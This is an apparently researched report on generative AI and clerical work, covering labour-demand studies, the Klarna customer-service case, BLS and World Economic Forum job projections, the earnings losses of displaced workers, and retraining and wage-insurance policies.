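Employers can change clerks' tasks without changing the number of clerks they employ. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) looked for such changes in a sample of 9.4 million American job advertisements, drawn from 188 million posted online between January 2021 and June 2025. They used a language model to list the tasks in each advertisement and estimate which ones AI could speed up substantially.

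The average exposure of advertised work rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. For example, an office that advertises for a data entry clerk and a receptionist could lower its average by no longer advertising the clerk's job, which is more exposed, or by keeping both jobs and removing typing from the receptionist's duties. From the third quarter of 2023, changes in which jobs employers advertised accounted for 52% of the decline, and changes to the tasks within similar jobs for 39.5%. The rest came from the two happening together.

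For senior jobs, 71% of the change came from which jobs employers advertised. For junior jobs, both the mix of jobs advertised and the duties within them changed. A young applicant may therefore find fewer of the usual openings and different duties in those that remain.

Job advertisements show what employers asked for, which may differ from what the new employee does. Exposure also peaked months before ChatGPT came out, so something else probably started the decline. A fall in average exposure doesn't show how many openings there are. According to the Daily Herald, Goldman Sachs economists found that openings in the occupations AI could most easily replace had dropped below their pre-pandemic level, while openings in other occupations had fallen more gradually.

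In early 2024, European workers reported little change in their tasks that could be traced to AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) uses face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries, who were asked whether technology had removed tasks from their jobs or created new ones. People who use AI may work in jobs that were changing anyway, so Henseke compared similar occupations in countries where AI use was more and less common. He found no clear effect on tasks lost or gained.

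Only 12% of the European workers were using generative AI for their jobs, and in some countries fewer than 3%. In the United States the share rose from 26% in late 2024 to 43% in early 2026, so the survey may have been done too early. Women used AI less than men did, especially in the most exposed occupations. Most clerical workers are women, and if the same gap exists in clerical work, many of them have had less practice with the tools than their male colleagues.

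The Danish survey found that about 8% of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks at workplaces that did nothing to promote AI, compared with about 17% at workplaces that did. Some of these tasks involved checking what the AI produced or writing rules for its use. They are a small example of the reinstatement effect, but a new task may need less labour than the old one. For example, a secretary may spend less time checking AI-written minutes than she used to spend writing them.

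Employers' policies strongly affected how much people used AI. Where the employer did nothing, about 40% of Danish workers in exposed occupations had tried a chatbot at work and 7% used one every day. Where the employer encouraged chatbots, supplied its own and trained people to use them, 93% had tried one, 28% used one every day, and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Even these workplaces had not changed how many people they employed.

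### Klarna's customer service

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an assistant built with OpenAI's models had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and that customers were as satisfied with it as with people. It also said that solving a customer's problem now took under two minutes, down from 11.

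In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept its AI assistant but began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person. The favourable early figures came from Klarna itself, and as in the Taobao trial, satisfied customers and shorter chats did not guarantee better service.

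Klarna bought much of its customer service from outsourcing companies. When it needed fewer agents, the work disappeared from other firms' call centres, some of them abroad, and Klarna did not have to lay off 700 people of its own. Employment records for Klarna, or even for Sweden, would miss many of those losses. Siemiatkowski described the jobs that came back as remote work for agents who would log in when needed, and compared the arrangement to Uber's. Someone who had lost a steady customer service job might have been able to return only as an on-demand worker.

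## Forecasts of clerical jobs lost and other jobs gained

*Employment Projections* (2026), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), forecasts that the United States will lose 752,100 office and administrative support jobs between 2025 and 2035, a fall of 4.0%. No other occupational group is expected to lose as many. Total employment is forecast to grow by 5.9 million, or 3.5%, after growing 10.9% in the previous decade. This growth far exceeds the clerical losses, but the BLS's projection method largely guarantees that result.

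### How the BLS makes its projections

BLS economists begin with workers and get to jobs in particular occupations last:

1. They project the labour force, meaning everyone who will be working or looking for work in 2035.
2. They project the size of the economy, assuming full employment, so that nearly everyone who wants a job has one.
3. They divide output and jobs among about 300 industries.
4. They project each industry's staffing pattern, which is the share of its jobs in each occupation, and add up every occupation across industries.

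Suppose law firms employ a million people and 10% of them are secretaries. If the firms grow to 1.1 million employees but the share of secretaries drops to 8%, the number of secretaries falls from 100,000 to 88,000.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics accounts for AI mainly at the fourth step. Its *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment* explains that staff used published exposure scores, including those of Eloundou and colleagues, to choose which occupations to research. They then considered whether AI would let fewer people do the work and whether it would also raise demand for that work. They reasoned that chatbots can sort customer service enquiries and leave the harder ones to people, so fewer agents may be able to serve a growing number of customers.

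*Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) shows how AI can affect two jobs in the same office differently. The number of lawyers is projected to grow by 5.2% from 2023 to 2033, but the number of paralegals by only 1.2%. AI speeds up document review, which takes up much of a paralegal's time, but a lawyer still has to check the result and advise the client.

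The BLS adjusts its projection for an occupation only where it finds convincing evidence of a change. Otherwise it assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, projected output would rise and projected employment would stay the same. Uneven gains would change the mix of jobs, but the BLS has no data to estimate them. It warns that if technology advances much faster than in the past, its methods "are unlikely to yield reasonable results".

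The assumption of full employment matters most for the question of whether new jobs will replace the old. Because the BLS ties the number of jobs to the number of workers, it never projects an overall shortage of either. If its economists projected that clerical work would lose three million more jobs, their method would add about three million jobs elsewhere. The projected slow growth in total employment mostly reflects slow growth in the labour force, not a prediction that AI will destroy jobs.

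### Clerical losses to 2035

The table gives the expected losses in ten clerical occupations, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Occupation | Change in jobs, 2025–35 | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General office clerks | −156,200 | −6.0 |
| Customer service representatives | −141,800 | −5.3 |
| Secretaries, except legal, medical and executive | −114,100 | −6.0 |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | −85,600 | −5.6 |
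| Shipping, receiving and inventory clerks | −62,800 | −7.6 |
| Bank tellers | −44,700 | −13.2 |
| Data entry keyers | −33,600 | −25.5 |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | −25,400 | −15.9 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | −16,000 | −1.7 |
| Word processors and typists | −13,900 | −34.4 |

The steepest projected declines are in small occupations. Typists would lose a third of their jobs, partly because the BLS expects other workers, as well as software, to take over their work, TechInformed reports. But the four largest occupations would together lose about half a million jobs, equal to two-thirds of the net loss for the whole group.

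These projected declines are slower than recent ones. The number of American secretaries fell by about 2.5% a year in the two decades after 2004, and the BLS now expects the number of general secretaries to fall by about 0.6% a year. Customer service lost almost as many jobs in the year to May 2025 as the BLS expects it to lose in ten years. By Deming and colleagues' count, clerical work's share of all jobs fell by 22% in the decade to 2022, while the new projections imply a fall of about 7%.

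The BLS in effect expects clerical employment to decline more slowly just as machines get much better at clerical work. That could happen if older software has already eliminated the jobs that were easiest to automate, but the BLS's cautious forecasting method seems a more likely explanation. A year earlier, the BLS projected that clerical employment would fall by 3.9% over 2024–34, so a year of rapid progress in AI hardly changed the forecast.

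### Where the American replacement jobs come from

All other occupations gain about 6.7 million jobs, or nine for every clerical job lost. That ratio is misleading because the labour force also grows, by about 5.9 million workers. If each of them takes a job, roughly 750,000 new jobs are left, which matches the number of clerical jobs lost. The numbers match because the forecast assumes full employment, so the match is not evidence that displaced clerks will find work.

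The projections are more useful for showing which jobs might grow, and why. The BLS projects that private healthcare and social assistance will add over 2.2 million jobs, about 37% of the total increase, which it attributes to an ageing population and more chronic illness. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) lists 847,300 projected new jobs for home health and personal care aides alone, more than the entire clerical loss. Most of these jobs would appear even without language models.

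The jobs that AI creates are harder to count. The industry that includes data centres adds 120,400 jobs, and utilities add 58,800, partly because data centres need electricity. Together they add about one job for every four clerical jobs lost. Professional, scientific and technical services add another 926,700, which the BLS attributes to demand for AI systems, research and consulting. But that sector also includes law firms, accountants and vets, whose growth may have little to do with AI. Counting the whole sector would bring the total to 1.1 million, or about three new jobs for every two clerical jobs lost.

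AI probably creates somewhere between those two numbers of jobs, so the projections don't show whether it creates as many as clerical work loses. Even an exact count would leave out AI's effects outside clerical work. The BLS also expects AI to reduce demand for some sales and media workers, and it attributes some of the clerical decline to older technology.

### What large employers expect

For *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026), the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,500 employers, with over 24 million workers between them in 55 economies, what they think will happen to jobs. The Forum estimates that 217 million jobs will be created worldwide by 2032 and 128 million displaced. The net gain of 89 million is 6% of current employment, as the Forum measures it.

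Clerical roles are forecast to decline the most, although the Forum counts cashiers as clerical and American statistics do not. *One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs* (Gibson, 2026) lists the largest losses as 11 million cashiers, 5 million stock-keeping clerks and 5 million administrative assistants. *AI to create 217 million jobs, displace 128 million workers by 2032* (IANS, 2026) reports that employers expect the number of administrative assistants to fall by 22% and of data-entry clerks by 25%.

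That is a much faster decline than the BLS expects. If the number of general secretaries in the United States fell by 22%, the country would lose about 416,000 jobs in roughly half the time the BLS expects it to take to lose 114,100. Employers also expect 22% fewer web developers, while the BLS expects nearly 4% more.

AI creates and displaces more jobs than any other trend in the Forum's survey, but the two effects almost cancel out. Gibson reports about 19 million jobs created and 18 million displaced. Those figures are rounded, and the Forum's own figure for the net gain is 0.4 million. The other 88.6 million net new jobs come from other causes, including 11.2 million from growing working-age populations and 10.1 million from climate and energy trends. All technology trends together add 23 million, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *WEF报告：AI虽剧烈颠覆就业 2032年仍将净增8900万岗位* (2026),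 so nearly all of the gain from technology comes from trends other than AI, such as cybersecurity and digital infrastructure.

| | BLS: United States, 2025–35 | World Economic Forum: worldwide, to 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical jobs lost | 0.75 million | 5 million administrative assistants and 5 million stock-keeping clerks |
| Net growth in all jobs | 5.9 million | 89 million |
| Jobs created by AI | Roughly 0.2 to 1.1 million, before subtracting any losses | About 19 million, or 0.4 million after subtracting losses |
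| Jobs from population change | Most of the 2.2 million in healthcare and social assistance | 11.2 million from growing working-age populations |

The Forum's headline figure of 89 million new jobs is therefore poor evidence that AI creates replacement work. By its figures, AI creates only slightly more jobs than it displaces. The largest gains are for agricultural workers (12 million), construction workers (10 million) and nurses (8 million). Many of the farm jobs are probably in poorer countries with young populations, so they don't help bookkeepers who lose their jobs in the United States.

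### What an employer survey cannot know

An employer knows its own plans reasonably well, but employment in 2032 also depends on much that happens outside the company. Ten firms may each expect to take customers from the others and hire more staff, but they can't all be right. Surveys also leave out firms that don't exist yet, which may create many of the new jobs or put existing employers out of business. The Forum surveys mainly large companies, while many clerks work for schools, clinics and small firms.

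Employers know no more than anyone else about what AI will be able to do in five years. Those who answered a survey in 2021, for example, could not have planned for ChatGPT.

The worldwide numbers also depend heavily on modelling. The World Economic Forum's *Jobs outlook* describes how the previous edition combined employers' expectations of growth or decline with employment data from the International Labour Organization. The figure of five million administrative assistant jobs lost is an estimate, not a count of cuts that employers have planned. Only 24% of employers in the new survey named growing working-age populations as a key trend, yet that trend has the largest net effect on jobs in the forecast. Since more than 60% of employers cited trends from at least three of the Forum's five areas, assigning each job to a single cause involves a good deal of guesswork. For example, a hospital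 may hire a nurse because its town is growing, its patients are older, and new software has freed money for her salary.

The Forum's forecasts have also shifted from a net loss of jobs to a net gain. It once expected 69 million jobs to be created and 83 million displaced by 2027, a net loss of 14 million, according to Allwork.Space's *WEF expects 23% of jobs will change by 2027* (2024). The 2025 edition forecast a net gain of 78 million by 2030. Some of the difference may come from changes in which jobs the Forum counts. None of the target years has arrived, so it is too early to tell which edition was closest.

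### How earlier forecasts turned out

Older forecasts can be checked against what happened. The most famous is *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine learning researchers judged whether computers could do all the tasks in each of 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model to find how those judgements related to job characteristics, such as a need for originality or persuasion, and to estimate a probability of automation for 702 occupations.

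The BLS published its own projections for 2012–22 in the same year. The table compares both with what had happened by 2025.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability of automation | BLS projection, 2012–22 | Actual change in jobs, 2012–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries, except legal, medical and executive | 96% | +13% | −19% |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 98% | +11% | −15% |
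| General office clerks | 96% | +6% | −13% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 96% | +14% | −6% |
| Customer service representatives | 55% | +13% | +13% |

The BLS expected all five occupations to grow, but four shrank. It projected more than 300,000 additional general secretaries, and by 2025 there were over 400,000 fewer. The last column covers three more years and a pandemic, and some general secretaries may have been reclassified as medical secretaries, but these complications can hardly account for errors this large.

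Frey and Osborne did better at predicting the direction of change. The four occupations they considered almost certain to be automatable shrank, and the one they considered about as likely as not to be automatable grew. But their scores were a poor guide to how much employment would fall. Occupations with a 96% probability lost between 6% and 19% of their jobs. The scores also failed for some other occupations. Heavy truck drivers had a 79% probability, but their number grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023, according to Machovec and colleagues.

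Such growth doesn't prove the scores wrong. Frey and Osborne estimated whether computers could do a job, which is closer to measuring exposure than to forecasting employment, and the two decades they considered aren't over. But many people quoted the 47% as a forecast of job losses, and as a forecast it has been wrong so far. Their fairly low score for customer service also looks dated, because machines can now hold a conversation.

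Michael Handel, a sociologist at the BLS, studied what happened to 11 occupations at risk from AI between 2008 and 2018. *AI Hasn't Been So Bad for Jobs* reports that employment grew in many of them. His study is a good reason to distrust lists of occupations expected to disappear, but it ends before language models could do much office work.

Machovec and colleagues defend the BLS's caution with two earlier decisions. In the 2010s, the BLS rightly chose not to adjust its projections for driverless trucks. In the early 2000s, it did adjust for digital cameras, and projected a 23.6% fall in the number of workers who process photographs between 2004 and 2014. The BLS was right that the technology would shrink the occupation, but it projected only about a third of the decline, as the number fell by 67%, from 86,300 to 28,800.

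The BLS has also been too pessimistic about total employment. *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2022–32* projected 169.1 million jobs in 2032, but the total had already reached 170.3 million in 2025. Judging by this record, clerical losses seem more likely to be above 752,100 than below it, and total employment could still exceed the BLS's projections.

### If the losses are much larger

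In 2023 the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, estimated in *Generative AI and the future of work in America* that by 2030 the United States could need 1.6 million fewer clerks and 710,000 fewer administrative assistants than in 2022. That is three times the loss the BLS expects, over a shorter period.

The difference comes mainly from assumptions about how quickly employers adopt the technology. The BLS assumes that change will come at its usual pace. McKinsey estimated when machines would be able to do each kind of work and how long firms would take to install them, then used the midpoint between a fast and a slow scenario. At that midpoint, technology could take over tasks that fill almost 30% of American working hours by 2030.

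Total clerical employment has hardly changed since 2022, so most of the loss McKinsey forecast would have to happen in the next four years. Employers would have to turn saved time into fewer posts much faster than they have so far. But McKinsey made its forecast when GPT-4 was the best model available, and AI can now do much more of the work. Even if AI doesn't speed up the decline, a repeat of the decline in the decade to 2022 would eliminate about 3.6 million clerical jobs by 2035.

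Where displaced clerks could go depends heavily on how many clerical jobs are lost. On the BLS's figures, healthcare and social assistance would add about three jobs for every clerical job lost. On McKinsey's estimate of clerical losses, the sector would add about one, and if losses matched those of the last decade, about six for every ten. Young people entering the workforce would want those jobs too. Most of the replacement work would then have to come from industries whose growth nobody has forecast, or from new work that doesn't yet have a job title.

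## What happens to displaced clerical workers and what helps them

About 330,000 Americans lost clerical jobs they had held for at least three years between January 2021 and December 2023, because their employer closed, moved, ran short of work or abolished their position. They made up only about 2% of clerical workers. By January 2024, 68.4% of those displaced were working again, 17.0% were looking for work and 14.6% had left the labour force, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Long-tenured displaced workers by occupation of lost job and employment status* (2024). The share working was similar among other displaced workers, at 65.7%.

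The next survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), covers 2023 to 2025 and combines clerical workers with sales workers. It found 69.2% of them back at work, again close to the rate for other groups. But among all displaced workers who moved from one full-time job to another, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from 62% two years earlier. Re-employment was lower among older workers, at 57.3% for those aged 55 to 64 compared with 72.9% for those aged 25 to 54.

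In 2025, 26% of unemployed sales and office workers had been looking for work for at least 27 weeks, compared with 23% of all unemployed people, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployed people by occupation, industry, and duration of unemployment*.

### Following laid-off workers through their earnings records

A survey can ask a clerk what she earned before and after a layoff, but not what she would be earning if she had kept her job. Economists estimate this with a method from Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*. American employers report each employee's pay to the state every quarter, for unemployment insurance. Jacobson and colleagues used these records for a 5% sample of Pennsylvania's workers from 1974 to 1986:

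1. They selected people who had been with the same employer for at least six years.
2. They picked out those who left a firm whose workforce had shrunk by more than 30% from its peak in the late 1970s. Most people who leave such a firm have been laid off, not dismissed for poor work.
3. They compared these workers' pay, from five years before they left to six years after, with the pay of similar people who kept their jobs throughout.
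4. They subtracted any difference that already existed at the start.

Suppose two bookkeepers both earn $12,000 a quarter. Ten years later, the one who kept her job earns $13,500, and the one laid off halfway through earns $10,500. The layoff has cost her $3,000 a quarter, although her own pay has dropped by only $1,500.

Six years after a mass layoff, the Pennsylvania workers still earned 25% less than expected, and their pay had recovered little after the third year. It had begun to fall three years before they left, partly because their struggling employers first laid them off temporarily. If Jacobson and colleagues had used only one year of earlier pay for comparison, they would have found a loss barely half as large. Surveys that compare later pay only with pay in the lost job may therefore understate the loss.

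Later studies found smaller but still large earnings losses. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* (Couch and Placzek, 2010) covered Connecticut, and *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2017) covered Washington State.

| Study | Where and when workers lost their jobs | Earnings loss |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobson and colleagues | Pennsylvania, 1980–86 | 25% after six years |
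| Couch and Placzek | Connecticut, 2000–01 | Over 30% at first, up to 15% after six years |
| Lachowska and colleagues | Washington State, 2008–10 | 16% after five years |

Couch and Placzek conclude that Pennsylvania's losses were larger because an unusually high share of its laid-off workers claimed unemployment benefits, and losses are concentrated among claimants. The local economy mattered too. Workers laid off around Pittsburgh, where unemployment was very high, lost about $700 a quarter more than those around Philadelphia. But Jacobson and colleagues estimate that average losses would have been only 30% smaller if the whole state had done as well as Philadelphia.

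A 16% loss would cost a general secretary on the median wage about $7,600 a year. If it lasted from age 48 to 63, the total would be about $114,000. These estimates are rough because the studies cover people with long service who lost their jobs in mass layoffs, and 70% of the Washington sample were men. The studies also leave out people who stopped working, as some older telephone operators did after the switch to dialling.

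None of these studies reports results for clerks alone. The closest figure is for people laid off by Pennsylvania's financial and service firms, who were losing $2,530 a year in earnings five years later, in 1987 dollars. Steelworkers and others laid off in primary metals were losing $11,200. Losing an office job may therefore cost workers less, but the figure for financial and service firms covers all their laid-off workers, not just clerks, and it excludes the many clerks who worked in factory offices.

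Washington's records also include hours worked. In the first year after a layoff, people earned less almost entirely because they worked fewer hours. In a later version of the study, Lachowska and colleagues conclude that the lasting losses came mainly from lower hourly pay, which dropped at the layoff and recovered slowly. Only 17% of the losses came from leaving an employer that paid unusually well. A clerk who is back at work full-time may therefore still earn much less than she would have without the layoff.

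### When technology is the cause

Technological change may permanently eliminate a laid-off worker's old kind of job, or change it so much that she no longer qualifies for it, whereas jobs lost in a recession may come back. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, estimate that technological change accounts for 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss in the United States.

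The Stone Centre's *Technological change and the consequences of job loss* measured how quickly each occupation's job advertisements began to ask for computer and software skills between 2007 and 2017, and matched this to survey data on displaced workers. It found that workers from the occupations that changed fastest lost the most earnings, and that the losses came from those who left their occupation. For example, an accounts clerk who doesn't know the software that employers now want may become a receptionist, a job that uses her remaining skills but pays less.

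This suggests that training could prevent part of the loss. But Braxton and Taska studied jobs that came to require new skills, not jobs that disappeared. If software does all of a data entry keyer's work, she can't get that work back by learning the software.

Layoffs also seem to do more harm to workers in routine jobs. In *Occupational Routine-Intensity and the Costs of Job Loss*, Blien, Dauth and Roth (2019) found that Germans who lost routine jobs in mass layoffs between 1980 and 2010 had larger and longer-lasting losses than those laid off from less routine jobs.

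The investment bank Goldman Sachs followed more than 20,000 Americans from two generations and identified the occupations that technology was shrinking fastest in each decade since 1980. Fortune (2026) reports that people displaced from those occupations took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers and lost over 3% more in real pay. Their real earnings still lagged by 10 percentage points ten years later, according to the Oregon television station KTVZ. The initial loss is much smaller than in the state records, probably because the bank's sample includes many people who had not been in their jobs for long.

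Workers lose less on average when their occupation shrinks slowly than when they are laid off. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* followed Swedish workers from 1986 to 2013 and compared people whose occupations later declined with similar people whose occupations did not. Those in declining occupations lost 2% to 5% of average cumulative earnings, or between six and eighteen months' pay over 28 years. The lowest-paid people in each occupation lost considerably more. The average loss is smaller than the loss from a layoff because it includes people who kept their jobs or left when it suited them. A laid-off worker who loses 16% of their pay each year for fifteen years loses nearly two and a half years' pay in total.

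How employers shrink their clerical staff may therefore matter to workers as much as how many posts they remove.

### Who could cope with losing a clerical job

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, built an index of adaptive capacity for 356 occupations, which cover 95.9% of the American workforce. It has four components:

- **Savings:** the typical worker's wealth, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles, and subtracting unsecured debts such as credit card balances.
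- **Transferable skills:** how closely the occupation's skills and activities match those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones.
- **Local jobs:** how densely jobs of all kinds are packed into the places where the occupation's workers live.
- **Age:** the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

Manning and Aguirre put the components on a common scale, average them with equal weights and rank the results. A score of 14 means the average worker in that occupation is better placed than only 14% of American workers.

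| Occupation | Adaptive capacity (0–100) | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Secretaries, except legal, medical and executive | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 15 | 157,000 |
| General office clerks | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 23 | 831,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 30 | 965,000 |
| Legal secretaries | 37 | 155,000 |
| Web developers | 97 | 79,000 |

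Most workers who are highly exposed to AI are relatively well placed to adapt if they lose their jobs. According to *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), 37.1 million workers are in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, and 26.5 million of them are in occupations with above-average adaptive capacity, such as software and finance. But 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce studied, are also in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. Of these 6.1 million, about 5.5 million are in clerical occupations and 86% are women.

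Another version of Manning and Aguirre's paper, covering 300 occupations and 91.9% of the workforce, puts the vulnerable group at 3.3 million. This version is probably older, since the catalogue EconPapers lists their chapter under 2025, while the paper with the larger figure is dated 9 January 2026.

The 56 extra occupations explain at most part of the difference. They add only about 4% of the workforce, and a sample of 300 occupations would almost certainly have included the large clerical ones already. A likelier explanation is that some large occupations crossed the cut-off as the data changed. General office clerks score 22, just below the cut-off of 25. If they had scored 26, the total would have dropped from 6.1 million to 3.6 million, even though their circumstances would have been almost the same. In both versions the vulnerable workers are mainly clerical, and that finding is much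 more reliable than either total.

The four components don't all measure the same kind of help. Savings let people pay their bills during a longer job search, but the studies that Manning and Aguirre review found little effect on the next job's pay. In one of them, severance worth two months' earnings lengthened the search without noticeably raising wages. The evidence that age matters is stronger. Jacobson and colleagues found that losses depended only slightly on age, but the people in their sample were mostly in their thirties and forties, so we can infer little from it about a 60-year-old bookkeeper.

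Vulnerable workers are spread fairly evenly across the country, making up between 2.4% and 6.9% of the workforce in each urban area. The highest shares are in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, where universities and governments employ many clerks. If one large employer in such a town automated its offices, many people with similar skills could lose their jobs in the same year.

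The index works poorly when AI affects many related jobs at once. Manning and colleagues warn that their evidence comes mostly from local layoffs, in which related occupations stayed stable. In a broader disruption, they write, the supply of jobs may matter more than workers' own characteristics.

Large expected job losses in the occupations that suit a worker best may barely lower her score for transferable skills. The score averages her occupation's similarity to every other occupation, weighting each by its projected number of jobs. Suppose a clerk could move into only two occupations, each with a million jobs today. One is very similar to hers (0.9) but is projected to lose a quarter of its jobs, and the other is less similar (0.6) but stable. Her score is (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 1) ÷ 1.75, or 0.73, compared with 0.75 if neither occupation were shrinking.

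### From an office to a hospital

Employers expect many of the jobs closest to clerical work to shrink too. In the World Economic Forum's 2026 survey, 44% of the roles most similar to a declining role were also declining. About six in ten routes from declining to growing roles led into a different family of jobs. More than half of growing roles combined at least three broad groups of skills, compared with 14% of declining roles. These figures cover all declining roles worldwide and depend on employers' forecasts, but they fit the American projections, which show employment falling for office clerks, secretaries, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists.

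Healthcare is the obvious alternative because it is growing and has jobs at every level of education. The table compares an office clerk's pay in 2025 with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2024 figures for four healthcare jobs, rounded to the nearest thousand.

| Job | Median annual pay | Usual requirements |
|---|---|---|
| General office clerk | $45,000 | High school diploma |
| Home health or personal care aide | $35,000 | High school diploma and brief training on the job |
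| Medical assistant | $44,000 | Certificate, often about a year of study |
| Licensed practical nurse | $62,000 | About a year of study and a licence |
| Registered nurse | $94,000 | Nursing diploma or degree, and a licence |

A clerk could start soonest as a care aide, but the job pays over a fifth less and involves lifting and washing people. The BLS expects the most new jobs in this occupation. A medical assistant earns about as much as a clerk but usually needs a year of study first, so the move makes sense mainly for someone who expects clerical work to disappear.

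Practical nursing pays about $17,000 a year more than clerical work. If a clerk could have found another office job at her old pay, taking a year off work to train would cost her $45,000 in wages. She would need to work as a nurse for two to three years to earn that back, not counting fees, so the training is a good investment at 35 but may not be at 62.

Becoming a medical secretary requires the least retraining, and that occupation is growing. But medical secretaries do many of the same tasks as other secretaries, so a clerk who becomes one may have to change occupations again.

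Manning and Aguirre cite a study in which displaced workers who moved to jobs demanding more skill were earning as much within seven years as if they had never been displaced, while those who moved to jobs demanding less skill never caught up.

### Training for particular industries

The strongest evidence for training comes from randomised trials of sector-based programmes, which prepare people for specific jobs in an industry that is hiring locally. Programme staff screen applicants, teach skills that lead to a recognised certificate, and help trainees find work with employers the staff already know. When more suitable people apply than a programme can take, a lottery decides who gets a place. The winners and losers should be equally able and motivated, so any later difference in earnings is due to the programme.

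Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed these trials in 2022 and found that the programmes raised earnings by roughly 10% to 40%. The gains came largely from better-paid jobs, not just from more people working. Project QUEST in San Antonio, Texas, is especially relevant to clerks because it sent people, most of them women, to community colleges to train for healthcare jobs. Anne Roder and Mark Elliott followed 410 applicants and found that six years later, those who won a place were earning about $5,000 a year more than those who did not.

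Most participants in these trials had low wages or no job, and many were much younger than the typical secretary. The screening also turned away many applicants who lacked the basic skills or the time to finish. A government that opened the same course to every displaced clerk should expect smaller average gains.

Ordinary public training reaches far more people. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* used records of over 1.6 million periods of training in federally funded American programmes between 2012 and 2023. It compared trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI with similar people who received only help with their job search. The trainees gained about $1,470 a quarter, or nearly $5,900 a year. That is more than three-quarters of what a secretary would lose in a year from a 16% pay cut.

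The estimate could be too high, however, because trainees were not selected at random, and people who choose a course may be more determined than those who don't. Trainees from less exposed occupations gained more.

Trainees from exposed occupations who aimed for work that uses AI heavily gained 29% less than those who took more general training. On this evidence, teaching displaced clerks to use AI is not the best use of their time. The study estimates that between 25% and 40% of occupations are "AI retrainable", meaning that their workers earn more after moving into more AI-intensive jobs.

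### Adjustment assistance and wage insurance

For decades, the US Trade Adjustment Assistance program helped workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. It paid for training and for extra months of unemployment benefits while they trained, but it did not cover clerks replaced by software.

Studies of the programme have produced conflicting results. In a 2012 study for the US Department of Labor, Peter Schochet and colleagues found that participants still earned less in the fourth year than similar unemployed people. Long courses had kept participants out of work at first, and the two groups may have differed in ways the data didn't show.

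Benjamin Hyman found a way around this second problem in 2018. Government investigators decided whether each layoff was due to trade, and some approved many more cases than others. Cases were assigned to investigators almost at random, so Hyman could compare workers who had lenient investigators with workers who had strict ones. Approved workers earned a total of about $50,000 more over ten years. The yearly gain had disappeared by the end of the decade, which suggests that the training helped people recover faster but didn't permanently raise their earning power.

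Workers aged 50 or over in the programme could choose wage insurance instead of training. It paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, with a total limit of $10,000, if the new job paid no more than $50,000 a year. A bookkeeping clerk on $50,670 who became a receptionist on $38,010 would earn $12,660 less a year, so she would get $6,330 in the first year and the remaining $3,670 in the second.

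Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers who were just old enough to qualify for wage insurance when they lost their jobs with workers who were slightly too young. They reported in 2024 that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. They estimated that the scheme paid for itself, because people who return to work earlier pay more tax and claim fewer benefits.

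Wage insurance suits many clerical workers. A 58-year-old bookkeeper has little time to benefit from a long training course. By replacing part of her lost pay, wage insurance makes it easier for her to accept a worse-paid job before a long gap on her CV puts employers off. Unlike a basic income, it goes only to people who have found work. But the payments stop after two years, while earnings losses can last for decades.

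### Proposals for workers displaced by AI

Trade Adjustment Assistance stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022, after Congress let its authorisation lapse. Some researchers want a similar scheme that doesn't depend on trade. *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI*, from GovAI, the research centre where Manning works, recommends exploring "automation adjustment assistance" that could expand quickly if job losses rose.

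Such a scheme would need a rule for who qualifies. Investigators could check whether imports had risen in an industry, but it is much harder to prove that a school let its secretary go because of AI and not because of a smaller budget. When employers cut jobs by not replacing people who leave, no one would be eligible. Helping everyone who is laid off, whatever the reason, would avoid the need to prove the cause, but it would cost more and still not help young people who never got hired.

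In Route Fifty's *Most workers at risk from AI can transition, report finds*, Manning said that governments could make unemployment insurance longer and more generous, and pair claimants with career coaches. He said one worker might need better English and another might need to move to a different town. Judging by the research he and Aguirre review, longer benefits would mainly relieve hardship. Nine extra weeks of benefits in Austria raised pay in the next job by only 0.5%, and a German study found that longer benefits lowered it.

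The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2021) also recommends short-time compensation, in which a firm cuts everyone's hours instead of laying some people off, and unemployment insurance replaces part of the lost pay. If AI saved each of five secretaries one day of work a week, all five could work four days and nobody would lose her job. This works well in a temporary slump. With permanent automation it would mostly delay layoffs, although a delay is useful if one of the five is about to retire.

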